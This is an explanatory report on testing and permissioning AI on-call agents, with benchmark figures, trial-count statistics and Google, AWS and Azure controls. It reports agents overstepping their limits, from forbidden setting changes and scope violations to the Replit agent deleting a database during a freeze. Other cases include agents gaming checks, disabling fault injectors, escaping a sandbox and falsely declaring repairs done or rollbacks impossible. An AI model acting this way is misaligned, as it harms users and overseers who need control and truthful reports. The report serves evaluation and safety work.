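The average pass rates and the verdicts of the two gates both imply 1,861 failures, 87 fewer than the total. The shares in the table are therefore approximate, but the discrepancy is too small to change which problems were common.

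Of the 439 forbidden changes for which the researchers recorded the setting, 261 were in a different part of the application from the fault. Another 57 were to the right setting but went beyond the permitted value. The agents could not see the verifier's checks, so they may not have known about every limit they broke.

Many agents also stopped after finding one fault when there were more. On the 12 tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the scripted repair in 595 trials. Of those trials, 15 passed, and agents declared the work complete in 549.

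### Knowing when to stop

Agents often had little trouble finding the repair. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records, they eventually took every action in the scripted repair, but 672 of those 1,638 trials (41%) still failed.

About half of these 672 trials failed because the agent declared success before the service had recovered. Sometimes a restart was still in progress or a queue was still draining. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that kept the service outside its limits until somebody removed it. Fu and colleagues count 340 of these trials as failing only the outcome gate, but their table of verdicts lists only 246 such trials in the whole test, so the exact share is uncertain.

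Most of the rest failed the safety gate, often because the agent kept changing things after making the correct repair. In 145 trials, it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it corrected the number of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Agents often declared success too early, meaning before the service was healthy, even though those that declared sooner after their repair passed more often. Among trials with the complete repair, 72% passed if the agent declared success within two minutes of its last correct action, 60% if it took two to ten minutes, and 19% if it took longer. An agent that stops after 20 minutes has still declared too early if duplicate records remain in the database. In most of the trials that failed only the outcome gate, the service never returned to its limits while the verifier was monitoring it, so waiting alone would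 not have made them pass.

The pass rates don't show that stopping sooner causes success. An agent has no reason to continue once it sees a healthy service, but keeps working if it sees errors, so the errors can explain both the delay and the failure. Suppose agents complete the repair in 100 trials. The service recovers in 70, and in the other 30 it has damage that no agent will remove. If agents stop quickly in 50 of the 70 and 10 of the 30, the pass rate is 83% for quick agents and 50% for slow ones, even though the timing made no difference to any trial.

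Fu and colleagues compared trials of the same task and found that quick agents still did better on 11 of 12 tasks, by an average of 20 points. This rules out the explanation that slow agents had harder tasks, but two trials of one task can still differ in how much damage the fault has done. A fairer test would stop agents at random times after the complete repair.

Further changes probably do some of the harm, since the researchers found correct settings that agents later spoiled. Trials passed 70% of the time when the agent made no further changes and 53% when it made more. Read-only checks seem fairly safe. The pass rate was 63% for agents that made fewer than five, 66% for five to eight, and 52% for nine or more. An operator could therefore remove the agent's permission to make changes once it declares a repair and restore it only if the verifier finds a problem.

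More reasoning did not help much. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from -4.8 to +13.8 points, so there may be no gain. If the 4.6-point gain is real, each additional successful repair costs about $42, which is little compared with an outage that costs $1,000 a minute, so the stronger objection to high effort is that most repairs still fail.

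Agents also misjudge when to stop in other kinds of work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, describes agents that stop with plenty of time left because they overestimate how much they have completed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward work that looks finished without reliably checking that it is. Agents can also fail to recognize or report that they have finished. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents that act in a physical or simulated space, one model reached its goal in 399 trials but failed to report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around. On a live system, extra actions like these can break what the agent has just repaired.

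### Work left over after the repair

Gao and colleagues check whether the agent has cleaned up after a repair, which Fu and colleagues mostly don't. Their 12 tasks range from repairing databases to restoring power to a physical server, and agents have full administrator rights. The verifier can check a repair immediately, under continued load, after a restart, and at cleanup, when temporary resources and traces of the incident should be removed. Not every task uses all four checks.

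| | Clark and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the main check | When the agent submits | For 180 seconds after the agent stops | After the agent stops, with continued load on some tasks |
| Restart or repeated trigger | None described | Yes | On some tasks |
| Changes outside the permitted scope | None described | The trial fails | A language model flags risky commands, with no effect on the score |
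| Clean-up | None described | Damage from the fault | On two tasks |

Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted, and 38.9% of those on clean-up. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show how a single repair holds up over time. All the clean-up checks come from only two tasks, so the clean-up figure is a poor estimate of how often agents leave work unfinished in general.

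One of the two tasks reproduces an incident at a university computing centre. Engineers had rebuilt a server, and its new identity did not match the one in a central registry, so clients could not fetch data. Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and never compared the keys behind that status. Others corrected the mismatch but cut off a neighbouring server. The strongest attempts passed 14 of 15 checks but left in place a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only one of 54 attempts removed it. The marker would not have mattered to users, but the next engineer on call might have spent time on a problem that no longer existed.

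Partial credit can hide such omissions, so the researchers give each check a weight of 1.1 minus the share of attempts that passed it. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest may score about 0.53 instead of 0.875. Even so, the best combination, Claude Code with Fable 5, averaged 89.2% but got a perfect score on only 77.8% of its attempts. The lower figure is more relevant to an operator who wants to leave an agent unattended.

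In both tests, some agents tried to satisfy the checks without properly repairing the system, so the verifier has to be out of the agent's reach.

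## Testing an agent before it acts on production

A verifier can check a repair only after the agent has made it. To decide whether to let an agent change production, an operator needs evidence about repairs the agent hasn't made yet. That evidence has to come from tests that differ from production in important ways.

### Why a full rehearsal is impossible

An operator can copy live requests to a test cluster, but only requests that read data are safe to repeat in full. A copied order would charge the customer twice, so the test cluster needs a stand-in for the payment company. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions stand-ins that ignore the real service's limit on requests. An agent that retried every failed payment at once would pass a test with one of these, but in production the payment company might start refusing its requests. Copied requests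 also don't react to the agent. If the agent slows the site down, real users reload the page or leave, while the copies keep arriving at the original rate.

Privacy rules may forbid copying customers' records to a test system, and a smaller set of invented records behaves differently than the real data would. For example, suppose an index takes ten seconds to build on a test table with 1% of the real rows. If the time grows in proportion to the rows, the same command takes about 17 minutes in production and may block changes to the table the whole time.

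Some failures appear only above a certain load. The service in the retry example can't get stuck in a collapse below about 333 requests a second, so an agent tested at 70 requests a second, a tenth of the production load, will never face a retry storm. A test cluster is also too new to have a production system's history, such as settings that someone edited but that won't take effect until a restart.

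Even on a small system, nobody can test every combination of faults. Clark and colleagues' environment can pair faults with components in 3,623 ways. Those pairings form about 6.6 million combinations of two, and running each combination for half an hour, one after another, would take about 375 years.

Production also keeps changing after the test. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with less memory. They call the difference between the environment a test assumes and the real one the "model gap", and argue that no test before deployment can show that the assumed environment includes every future condition that matters. Even a formal proof covers only the conditions in its assumptions. They are writing about software that AI agents produce, but the argument applies equally to an agent on call. They advise writing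 down the important assumptions and monitoring them. For example, a team that has tested an agent at a certain traffic level should test it again when traffic doubles.

Operators therefore have to combine several partial tests. The table lists them roughly in order of the risk to users.

| Test | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded telemetry | Identical evidence for every agent | The effect of any action |
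| Live test cluster | Repairs that change a running system | Real traffic, data and history |
| Deliberate fault injection | Rare failures, as often as needed | Failures that nobody thought of |
| Replay of recent incidents | The company's own current failures | Whether a different repair would have worked |
| Shadow operation | Live incidents that nobody selected | Everything after the agent's first proposal |
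| Drills in production | Real users and real load | Failures too dangerous to stage |
| Limited release | The results of the agent's own repairs | Rare disasters, and the services left out |

### What a recorded incident can show

The easiest test to run gives the agent the telemetry of a past incident and asks for the cause, as Artificial Analysis does with its snapshots of Kubernetes incidents. The agent can't do any harm, and every agent gets the same evidence, so their results can be compared. But a snapshot contains only the readings that somebody collected. If the agent tries to ping the database, it gets no answer unless somebody sent the same ping at the time. Clark and colleagues object that snapshots leave out skills a test should measure, such as probing a system and watching how it responds.

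A recording of a past incident can't show what would have happened if the agent had been in charge. Suppose a service began to fail at 10:00, an engineer rolled back the latest release at 10:12, and the errors stopped at 10:15. Given the telemetry up to 10:12, an agent proposes a restart instead. A restart would have restored service for a few hours if the new release was slowly leaking memory, but it would have done nothing if the release contained a wrong setting. The telemetry up to 10:12 may fit both explanations, and the later telemetry comes from a system already running the old release.

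The recording shows one outcome of a rollback, drawn from T(s, rollback, s′) in the decision model, and no outcome of a restart, which would be drawn from T(s, restart, s′). If the agent had proposed the same rollback at 10:04, eight minutes before it happened, the recording still would not show how the system would have responded at that time.

A repair's success rate in past incidents can be misleading, however many incidents are collected, because engineers tend to choose a repair when they expect it to work. In a hypothetical set of 100 past incidents, 40 were memory leaks and 60 were bad releases. A restart fixes 90% of the leaks and none of the bad releases. The engineers usually recognized a leak, so they restarted the service in 30 of the leaks and only 5 of the bad releases. Their records show 27 successes in 35 restarts, or 77%. An agent that restarted the service in all 100 incidents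 would have succeeded in only 36. A statistician could correct for this difference if the records contained everything that influenced the engineers' choices, but the telemetry leaves out some influences, such as a remark from a colleague.

### AIOpsLab and ITBench

A test on a live test cluster can measure the effect of the agent's repair. Two early environments of this kind appeared in 2025. One of them, *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), starts a demonstration application, generates traffic, injects a fault and lets the agent investigate. It splits an incident into four tasks (detecting the failure, locating the faulty component, finding the cause and mitigating) and scores each one separately. Clark and colleagues criticize this split because, in a real incident, the evidence from earlier steps shapes the later ones.

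On Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab, the GPT-4 agent FLASH detected every failure. It found the cause in only 36% of the diagnosis problems but succeeded in 55% of the mitigation problems. OpsAgent, also using GPT-4, reached 67% on mitigation. Small differences between the agents' scores mean little because they seem to have faced different numbers of problems. FLASH's 54.55% fits 6 successes in 11 problems, while another agent's 30% fits 3 in 10.

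*ITBench* (Jha, Arora et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. Of its 94 scenarios, 42 are incidents, 50 are about compliance with security rules and two are about cloud costs. The incidents imitate failures that IBM had seen in its online products, such as a cache that keeps growing until memory runs out. The researchers published only 11 scenarios and kept the rest for judging new agents, which makes it harder for developers to tune an agent to the test.

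GPT-4o did best of the four models tested on the incidents in *ITBench*, diagnosing 13.8% and mitigating 11.4%. It mitigated only 2.9% of the half that came without traces. It mitigated 21% of the easy incidents, 12% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The summary of the first version gives 13.8% as the share of incidents resolved, but that was the diagnosis rate. The later version, which has 102 scenarios, gives 11.4%.

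These rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. The variation between repeated runs of the same incident matters more. Jha and colleagues ran every incident ten times with each model, and GPT-4o diagnosed one incident in eight of its ten runs, another in six and another in only one. They attribute the inconsistency to small changes in the live telemetry, which alter the text the model generates. A single success on a live cluster is therefore weak evidence that the agent would succeed again.

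ITBench counts a problem as mitigated when the alert clears, and that test is too easy to pass. Clark and colleagues report that a generic loop that restarts pods, with no diagnosis or language model, can clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems without fixing the defect. The loop would score 44% on those problems, compared with 50% for Stratus and 9% for the next best agent in tests by Chen and colleagues. Most of the gap between the two agents could therefore come from how readily they restart things. A team can guard against this by running a few trivial scripts on every problem, such as one that restarts everything and one that rolls back the latest change, and judging an agent by how far it outscores them.

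### Choosing which faults to inject

A team has to create a failure in the test cluster, and how it does so affects what the test measures. Ready-made tools such as Chaos Mesh kill pods, drop network packets or slow down processors. Clark and colleagues note that no defect causes these failures, so the only way to end them is to stop the tool. They found that 6 of 36 ITBench incident scenarios work this way. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the injection software runs in pods that the agent can find and disable. An agent that did so might pass, but the operator would learn nothing about how it handles a real network fault. A more realistic injection puts a defect into the system, such as a wrong port number or a disk sector that returns errors.

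Fault injection lets a team rehearse failures it has rarely seen, but only those that someone thinks to inject. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and mitigated 64% of the problems that Clark and colleagues took from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 18% of the problems involving kinds of failure that those two benchmarks lack. A team that had tested it only on the older problems would have expected a success rate on the new ones more than three times the actual rate.

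Test environments also have to keep the agent from reaching outside systems. Krentsel and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which agents taking cybersecurity tests escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised production systems.

### Google's nightly evaluations

Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of its own recent incidents, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Such a set reflects current production systems better than a fixed benchmark does, and its incidents come from the company that will use the agent.

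Each incident needs a correct answer, which Google derives from what its engineers did. A program reads the chat messages, notes and commands from the incident and arranges them into a timeline, including the hypotheses that the engineers considered. Google sorts the resulting labels into three grades:

- Bronze labels come from programs that follow rules of thumb.
- Silver labels also come from programs, but Google uses gold labels to measure how far it can trust them and sets a minimum quality.
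- Gold labels have an expert's confirmation.

Experts' time is scarce, so Google collects many gold labels during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which mitigation worked, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. A tired engineer might accept one that is slightly wrong. Google also selects a varied sample of incidents for manual review, which helps cover unusual failures. If 50 of 1,000 incidents are unusual, a random sample of 100 would include only about five.

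Wrong labels distort an agent's score. Suppose the agent names the right mitigation in 90% of incidents, but 15% of the bronze labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated and a wrong label never matches the agent's answer, the agent will appear right in only 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of incidents. A team that has used gold labels to estimate the 15% can divide the measured score by 0.85 to recover the true rate. This correction fails if the agent and the labelling program tend to make the same mistakes, because the agent then gets credit for some of its wrong answers. That might happen if they use similar language models.

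In the nightly tests, a language model grades the agent's investigation, and a fixed rule grades the mitigation it proposes. The mitigation must exactly match the engineers' repair, so a proposal to roll back is wrong unless it names the right program and version. This is sensible for an agent that will carry out its own proposals. But the agent also loses credit for a different repair that might have worked equally well, such as draining the site, because nobody can tell from a recording whether it would have. The score therefore measures how closely the agent reproduces the engineers' repairs, including any that were slow or unnecessary.

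### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent receives live incidents and proposes actions, but only engineers act. The agent has to work with the same late and incomplete telemetry as the engineers, and a proposal that arrives after they have fixed the problem is useless. Engineers should not see the proposals until the incident is over. Otherwise they may follow them, and their actions would match the proposals more often even if the agent had not improved.

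Incidents where the agent and the engineers choose different actions are the hardest to interpret, because the team learns only how the engineers' choice turned out. If they choose the same action in 45 of 60 incidents, whether the agent is better or worse than the engineers depends on the other 15. The team doesn't know how many of those 15 the agent would have resolved.

A reviewer can narrow this range by judging the proposals afterwards. A dry run, which reports what a command would change without changing it, also helps. Google requires every system that its agents use to support dry runs. Although a dry run can reveal that a command would have deleted the wrong volume, it can't establish that users' requests would have started succeeding again.

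Shadow operation also tests only the agent's first step. Once an engineer has acted, the team can't see how the agent would have responded if its own repair had failed, or whether it would have stopped at the right time. Many of the failures that Fu and colleagues recorded came after the correct repair, so shadow operation would have missed them.

### Drills in production

In a drill, a team deliberately causes a failure in production at a time it chooses. Netflix popularized the practice from around 2010 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down random servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Engineers now call such experiments chaos engineering. The team chooses a measure of normal service, such as orders per minute, and predicts that it will stay steady. The team then causes a failure in a small part of the system, compares that part with an undisturbed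 one, and stops if the damage exceeds a limit.

Google has held company-wide disaster-recovery exercises since 2006. These test people as well as software, for example by simulating the loss of a data centre or by barring key experts from helping. A team that uses an agent could similarly switch it off during some drills to check that its engineers can still repair the service.

Drills can test an agent on real traffic, and the drills themselves may cause few failures. A service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks handles about 2,200 in half an hour. If a half-hour drill makes 1% of them fail, that is 22 failed requests, out of the 3,000 that a 99.9% objective allows over the four weeks. The greater risk comes from the agent, because a mistaken repair could affect the other 99%. The agent's account therefore needs to be restricted to changing only what the drill affects, and an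 engineer needs to be ready to take over.

Some of the most important failures are too dangerous to cause on purpose. For example, a team can't responsibly corrupt its customers' records to test whether an agent can recover them. A drill on 1% of traffic also misses failures that occur only under full load.

### Limited release

In a limited release, the agent acts on its own for a few services or a few kinds of action. The fairest way to measure the result is to assign suitable incidents at random to the agent or to engineers. The team can't know how the other responder would have handled a particular incident, but it can compare the two groups' average results because engineers didn't choose who handled each one.

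Comparing an agent with engineers can take months. Suppose engineers restore service within the target time in 80% of incidents and the agent does so in 60%. A team needs about 80 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 incidents a month, collecting all 160 takes about eight months.

Teams tend to start with services that are easy to repair and have good backups, so an agent's success there is weak evidence of how it will do on other services. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) concludes that an agent should be given more authority only after an evaluation at the new level of authority has demonstrated recovery and acceptable side effects. Under this rule, good proposals in shadow operation would not be enough to let an agent act alone. But an agent can't act alone in production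 until somebody allows it to, so the first evidence has to come from test clusters and drills, which differ from ordinary production.

### How many trials are enough

Success rates of 60% or 80% are easy to measure compared with the rate of disasters. Let p be the probability that an agent causes a disaster, such as a permanent loss of customer data, in any one incident. The chance of handling n independent incidents without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is the solution of

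(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for large n is p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n. After n clean trials, a team can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Claim about the rate of disasters | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 125 years |

One disaster in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the second claim. No team will keep an agent unchanged for that many trials. A new model or new tools may change p, and strictly speaking the team would then have to restart the count.

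Repeating the same test adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. The 42 incidents in ITBench, with ten runs each, make 420 trials. If none had ended in disaster, 3/n would put the rate below 0.7%. But runs of the same incident tend to turn out alike. If m is the number of runs per incident and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same incident, then n trials are worth roughly this many independent ones:

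n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 420 trials are worth about 76, and the bound rises to about 4%.

Fault injection produces trials much faster. A team that injects 100 different faults a night has 3,000 trials in a month, but they may not be representative. Let q be the share of real incidents that belong to kinds the team never injects, and let pₜ and pᵤ be the rates of disaster for the tested and untested kinds. The overall rate is

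p = (1 − q) × pₜ + q × pᵤ

After 3,000 trials without a disaster, the agent's disaster rate on the kinds of incident tested is probably below 0.1%. But if 5% of production incidents are of untested kinds, and the agent causes a disaster in one in ten of those, its overall rate is at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit. No number of further trials on the same kinds of incident would reveal this.

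A team can also reach 3,000 incidents by pooling results from many services. Fifty services with 20 incidents a month each produce that many real incidents in three months. But the calculation then assumes that every service carries the same risk. Suppose one service has no working backup, and the agent causes a disaster in 1% of incidents there and in none elsewhere. That service contributes 60 of the 3,000 incidents, and there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 ends in disaster. The team would then conclude that the disaster rate is below 0.1%. This is true of the overall rate, which is 0.02%, but the rate for the service without a backup is ten times the limit.

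Pooled incidents may also share a cause. If one network failure hits all 50 services and the agent handles it well on each, the team can record 50 successes even though it has tested the agent on only one failure.

A team can manage with far fewer trials if a disaster requires two separate failures. Suppose the agent has to attempt a dangerous command and an independent check has to let it through. The agent attempts no such command in 100 incidents, and the check blocks all 100 dangerous commands that the team deliberately sends it. Each failure rate is then below about 3% with 95% confidence, so the rate of disasters is below 3% × 3% = 0.09%, or less than 1 in 1,000, after only 200 trials. Confidence in the combined figure is 90%, because either bound could be wrong. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are unrelated. If somebody has labelled a production database as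 a test copy, the agent may try to delete it, and a check that relies on the same label will let the deletion through.

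## Deciding what an agent may do without approval

A team can't realistically run enough trials to prove that an agent will almost never cause a disaster, so it also has to limit what the agent can do. It should set separate limits for each type of action, because an agent that restarts services reliably may still delete records it shouldn't.

### Four kinds of permission

An agent with read-only access inspects the system and reports what it finds. An agent that may also propose repairs recommends a specific one for an engineer to carry out. An agent that acts after approval makes the repair itself once an engineer agrees. An agent that acts alone within bounds needs no approval while it stays within limits the team set beforehand, such as which services it may change, how many copies of a service it may restart at once, and how often.

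The choice depends mainly on how hard the action is to reverse and on its blast radius, which is how much of the system, and how many users, it can affect. The cost of waiting for an answer matters too, as the act-or-ask calculation showed. A team might start like this:

| Action | Starting permission | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading metrics and logs | Act alone | The agent can't read passwords or customers' records |
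| Restarting one copy of a service | Act alone within bounds | The other copies are healthy |
| Draining traffic from a site | Act alone within bounds | A program confirms that the other sites can take the load |
| Rolling back a release | Act alone within bounds | The release did not change the format of stored data |
| Changing a table's structure | Act after approval | Somebody has tested the backup |
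| Deleting data | Propose | An engineer makes the deletion |

The row on rollbacks may soon be out of date. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when AI tools release dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back to the last good version can also remove a bug fix or security patch released in between. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature, which works if the developers built a switch for it.

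### Google's autonomy levels

An autonomy level is a stated division of investigating, approving and acting between people and an agent. Google uses five:

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the action | Handles unfamiliar incidents over several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
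| L3, high | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person |
| L4, full | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

L1 covers both read-only access and proposing actions. At L2 the agent acts after approval, and at L3 it acts alone within set limits. At L4 it plans a series of repairs for an incident that no playbook covers, tries something else when a repair fails, and stays in charge until the system is stable.

Google considers the step from L2 to L3 critical because at L3 nobody reviews an action before the agent takes it. An agent may move to L3 only for specific, well-defined scenarios, after sustained success when measured against expert-confirmed answers. AI Operator, the agent that responds first to many of Google's production alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

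These levels are less distinct in practice than in the table. When a repair by AI Operator fails, the agent investigates again and makes a new plan, which is part of Google's description of L4. Calling an agent "L3" is therefore vague unless the team also lists the actions and incidents to which that level applies.

### A traffic drain at Google

If AI Operator investigates an alert and concludes that a cell, a group of machines serving part of the traffic, is failing, it may decide to drain the cell. Its account can't run that command, so it has to send a request to Actus, a separate program through which Google's agents make changes to production.

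Actus gives agents a list of permitted tools and turns each request into an exact plan. It performs a dry run, checks that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions already under way. It also checks that the remaining cells have enough capacity and limits how many changes may happen at once, whether the request came from an agent or a person.

The capacity check matters because draining a cell moves its load to the others. Suppose a service has four cells that can each handle 1,000 requests a second. If each receives 600, draining one leaves the other three with 800 each. At a daily peak of 800 per cell, the same drain would leave them with 1,067 each and overload them all. The check for simultaneous actions matters because two drains can overload the service even when either alone would be safe. At 600 per cell, if two agents each drain a different cell, the remaining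 two receive 1,200 each.

Google also scores the risk of the action from current conditions, including recent releases, other incidents, the time of day and the remaining error budget. If the agent has asked to act alone and the risk is elevated, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Otherwise, it carries out the drain and checks whether it succeeded.

AI Operator then waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, it stops, although a cleared alert is a weak test of recovery. Otherwise, it investigates again. If it can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it passes the case and its notes to an engineer. Engineers can also use what Google calls a Red Button to pause every action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once.

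None of these checks tests the diagnosis. If AI Operator wrongly identifies a healthy cell as the cause, the drain still goes ahead as long as there is an open incident and the other cells have room. The drain does little harm because of the capacity check, but users keep getting errors from the cell that is actually failing. The method works well for drains because a simple sum predicts the worst effect, but no comparable sum exists for most configuration changes.

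### What Google's results measure

Google ran A/B tests comparing incidents in which engineers did and did not receive hypotheses generated by its AI systems. The hypotheses shortened the average time to mitigation by 10%. Google also reports that dashboards collecting the relevant evidence for each incident shortened mitigation by about 44% in the incidents they support. The second figure is harder to interpret because Google does not describe the comparison behind it, and the supported incidents may be ones that its engineers already understood well enough to build diagnostic tools for.

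Both figures measure how much AI helps people who still make the repair, so they are evidence for L1, and they come from the company that built the tools. For AI Operator, Google states only that it has run successfully across thousands of incidents. Google gives no rate of harmful autonomous actions, the number another company would most need before copying L3. That company can copy the checks, but it has to measure the rate on its own systems.

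### What two commercial agents may do by default

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an on-call agent called DevOps Agent. Since 25 August 2026, customers have been able to let it make changes that they explicitly request. By default, the agent can read but cannot create or modify anything, according to AWS's *What's new*.

A customer who wants the agent to make changes has to give it a role, which is a set of permissions, and switch the feature on. The ready-made policy in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows nearly everything except changes to identities, credentials and accounts. But the role is only an upper limit. According to AWS's guide, quoted in Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026), an operator has to approve every change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that operation alone. The agent will not delete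 resources even if the role allows it and the operator approves.

Takayama's tests also show that such limits can prevent an agent from making a repair it has planned. He removed a firewall rule so that an application lost its database. The agent planned to restore the rule but could not, because AWS's list of supported actions did not include the operation. In another scenario, the agent asked for approval and added a missing network route, and the application recovered.

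AWS now calls the product AWS Ops Agent in its documentation. Entries from December 2026 in AWS's *Document history* describe repair plans that run one stage at a time, with options to stop a plan or roll back its changes.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent asks before changing Azure infrastructure in Review mode, and in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and makes it the general default for a new agent. However, each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous, so a team that writes a plan for production incidents has to change the setting to follow Microsoft's recommendation.

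Permissions provide a second barrier. An agent has no access until the customer assigns it a group of resources, and at the Reader level it must ask an administrator for temporary permissions before changing those resources, even in Autonomous mode. Production systems are therefore exposed when an agent has the higher level, Privileged, and its response plan is unchanged. Even a Reader agent can make some changes. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* lists a role, given to every agent, that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, the account that holds a customer's resources. Wrongly closing an alert doesn't change the service, but it may delay the engineer who would have noticed the failure.

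Review mode also applies only to infrastructure actions. The agent can send emails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds separate controls. Waghmare and Sufi classify such messages as irreversible, so under their scheme, review mode leaves out some of the actions that most need approval.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switching the kinds that the team consistently approves to Autonomous. A team with 20 incidents a month would see 10 to 20 in that time. Even 20 incidents without a harmful proposal would show only that the rate of such proposals is probably below about 14%. That may be enough evidence to let the agent restart a test server, but not to let it do anything that touches customer data.

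### Instructions that leave the limits open

Approval rules often assume that an agent will recognize when it should ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine operations such as deleting a crashed pod, rolling back a test release or silencing an alert. Each operation has one correct action and is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

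They wrote 32 versions of every instruction and kept the system the same, so only the wording changed:

- Intent has four levels, from a full statement of the action to a vague request with hints that the system is in production.
- Target has four levels, from the exact name of the object to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels. The wording places the same operation either somewhere contained or on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread.

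Five combinations of agent and model worked through the resulting 2,208 instructions with confirmation prompts switched off. A program then compared the system before and after each run, and recorded a violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

| Agent and model | Asked a question | Correct and within bounds | Violation | Violation, as a share of runs with an action |
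|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

The headline result, violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, includes only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

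Vague targets led to the most violations. Among runs in which the agent acted, 32% contained a violation when the instruction named the exact object, and 91% did when the wording was vaguest. The 91% figure partly reflects the test design, since an agent that guesses among several objects will usually be wrong. The more worrying result is that agents given the vaguest targets still guessed and acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

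The agents acted almost as often when the prompt's wording suggested a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it suggested a contained operation (65.5%). A team therefore can't rely on an agent to become more careful on its own when the stakes rise, although a real production system may give stronger warnings than a few words in a prompt.

Asking more questions did not reliably prevent violations. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but it committed violations in about a third of runs in both. Its rate of correct actions was ten percentage points lower in Codex. The agent seems to have asked questions in place of correct actions, while still making the mistakes it did not recognize as doubtful.

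Agents exceeded the necessary scope most often on the kind of work an on-call agent does. They did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, compared with at most 38% in any other category. Ji and colleagues explain that these tasks go through shared controls, so an edit meant for one service can change the behaviour of many. Only 15 of the 69 tasks are of this kind, and the test used simulated versions of kubectl and similar tools. None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the rates may be too high for current agents. However, alerts are often vaguer than the instructions in this test, because they describe a symptom without specifying what to repair.

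### The Replit deletion and the Kiro dispute

A clear instruction can fail to stop an agent. In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

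Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both measures address the underlying problem, which was that the agent's account still had permission to delete the database during a freeze that existed only as text in a conversation.

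The second case is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment. The newspaper also described another incident involving a different Amazon AI tool.

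In a published correction, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It denied the claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

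On either account, the interruption probably could not have happened without the role, because Kiro could not have deleted an environment it lacked permission to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. Outsiders would need the logs of what Kiro proposed and who approved it to judge whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment.

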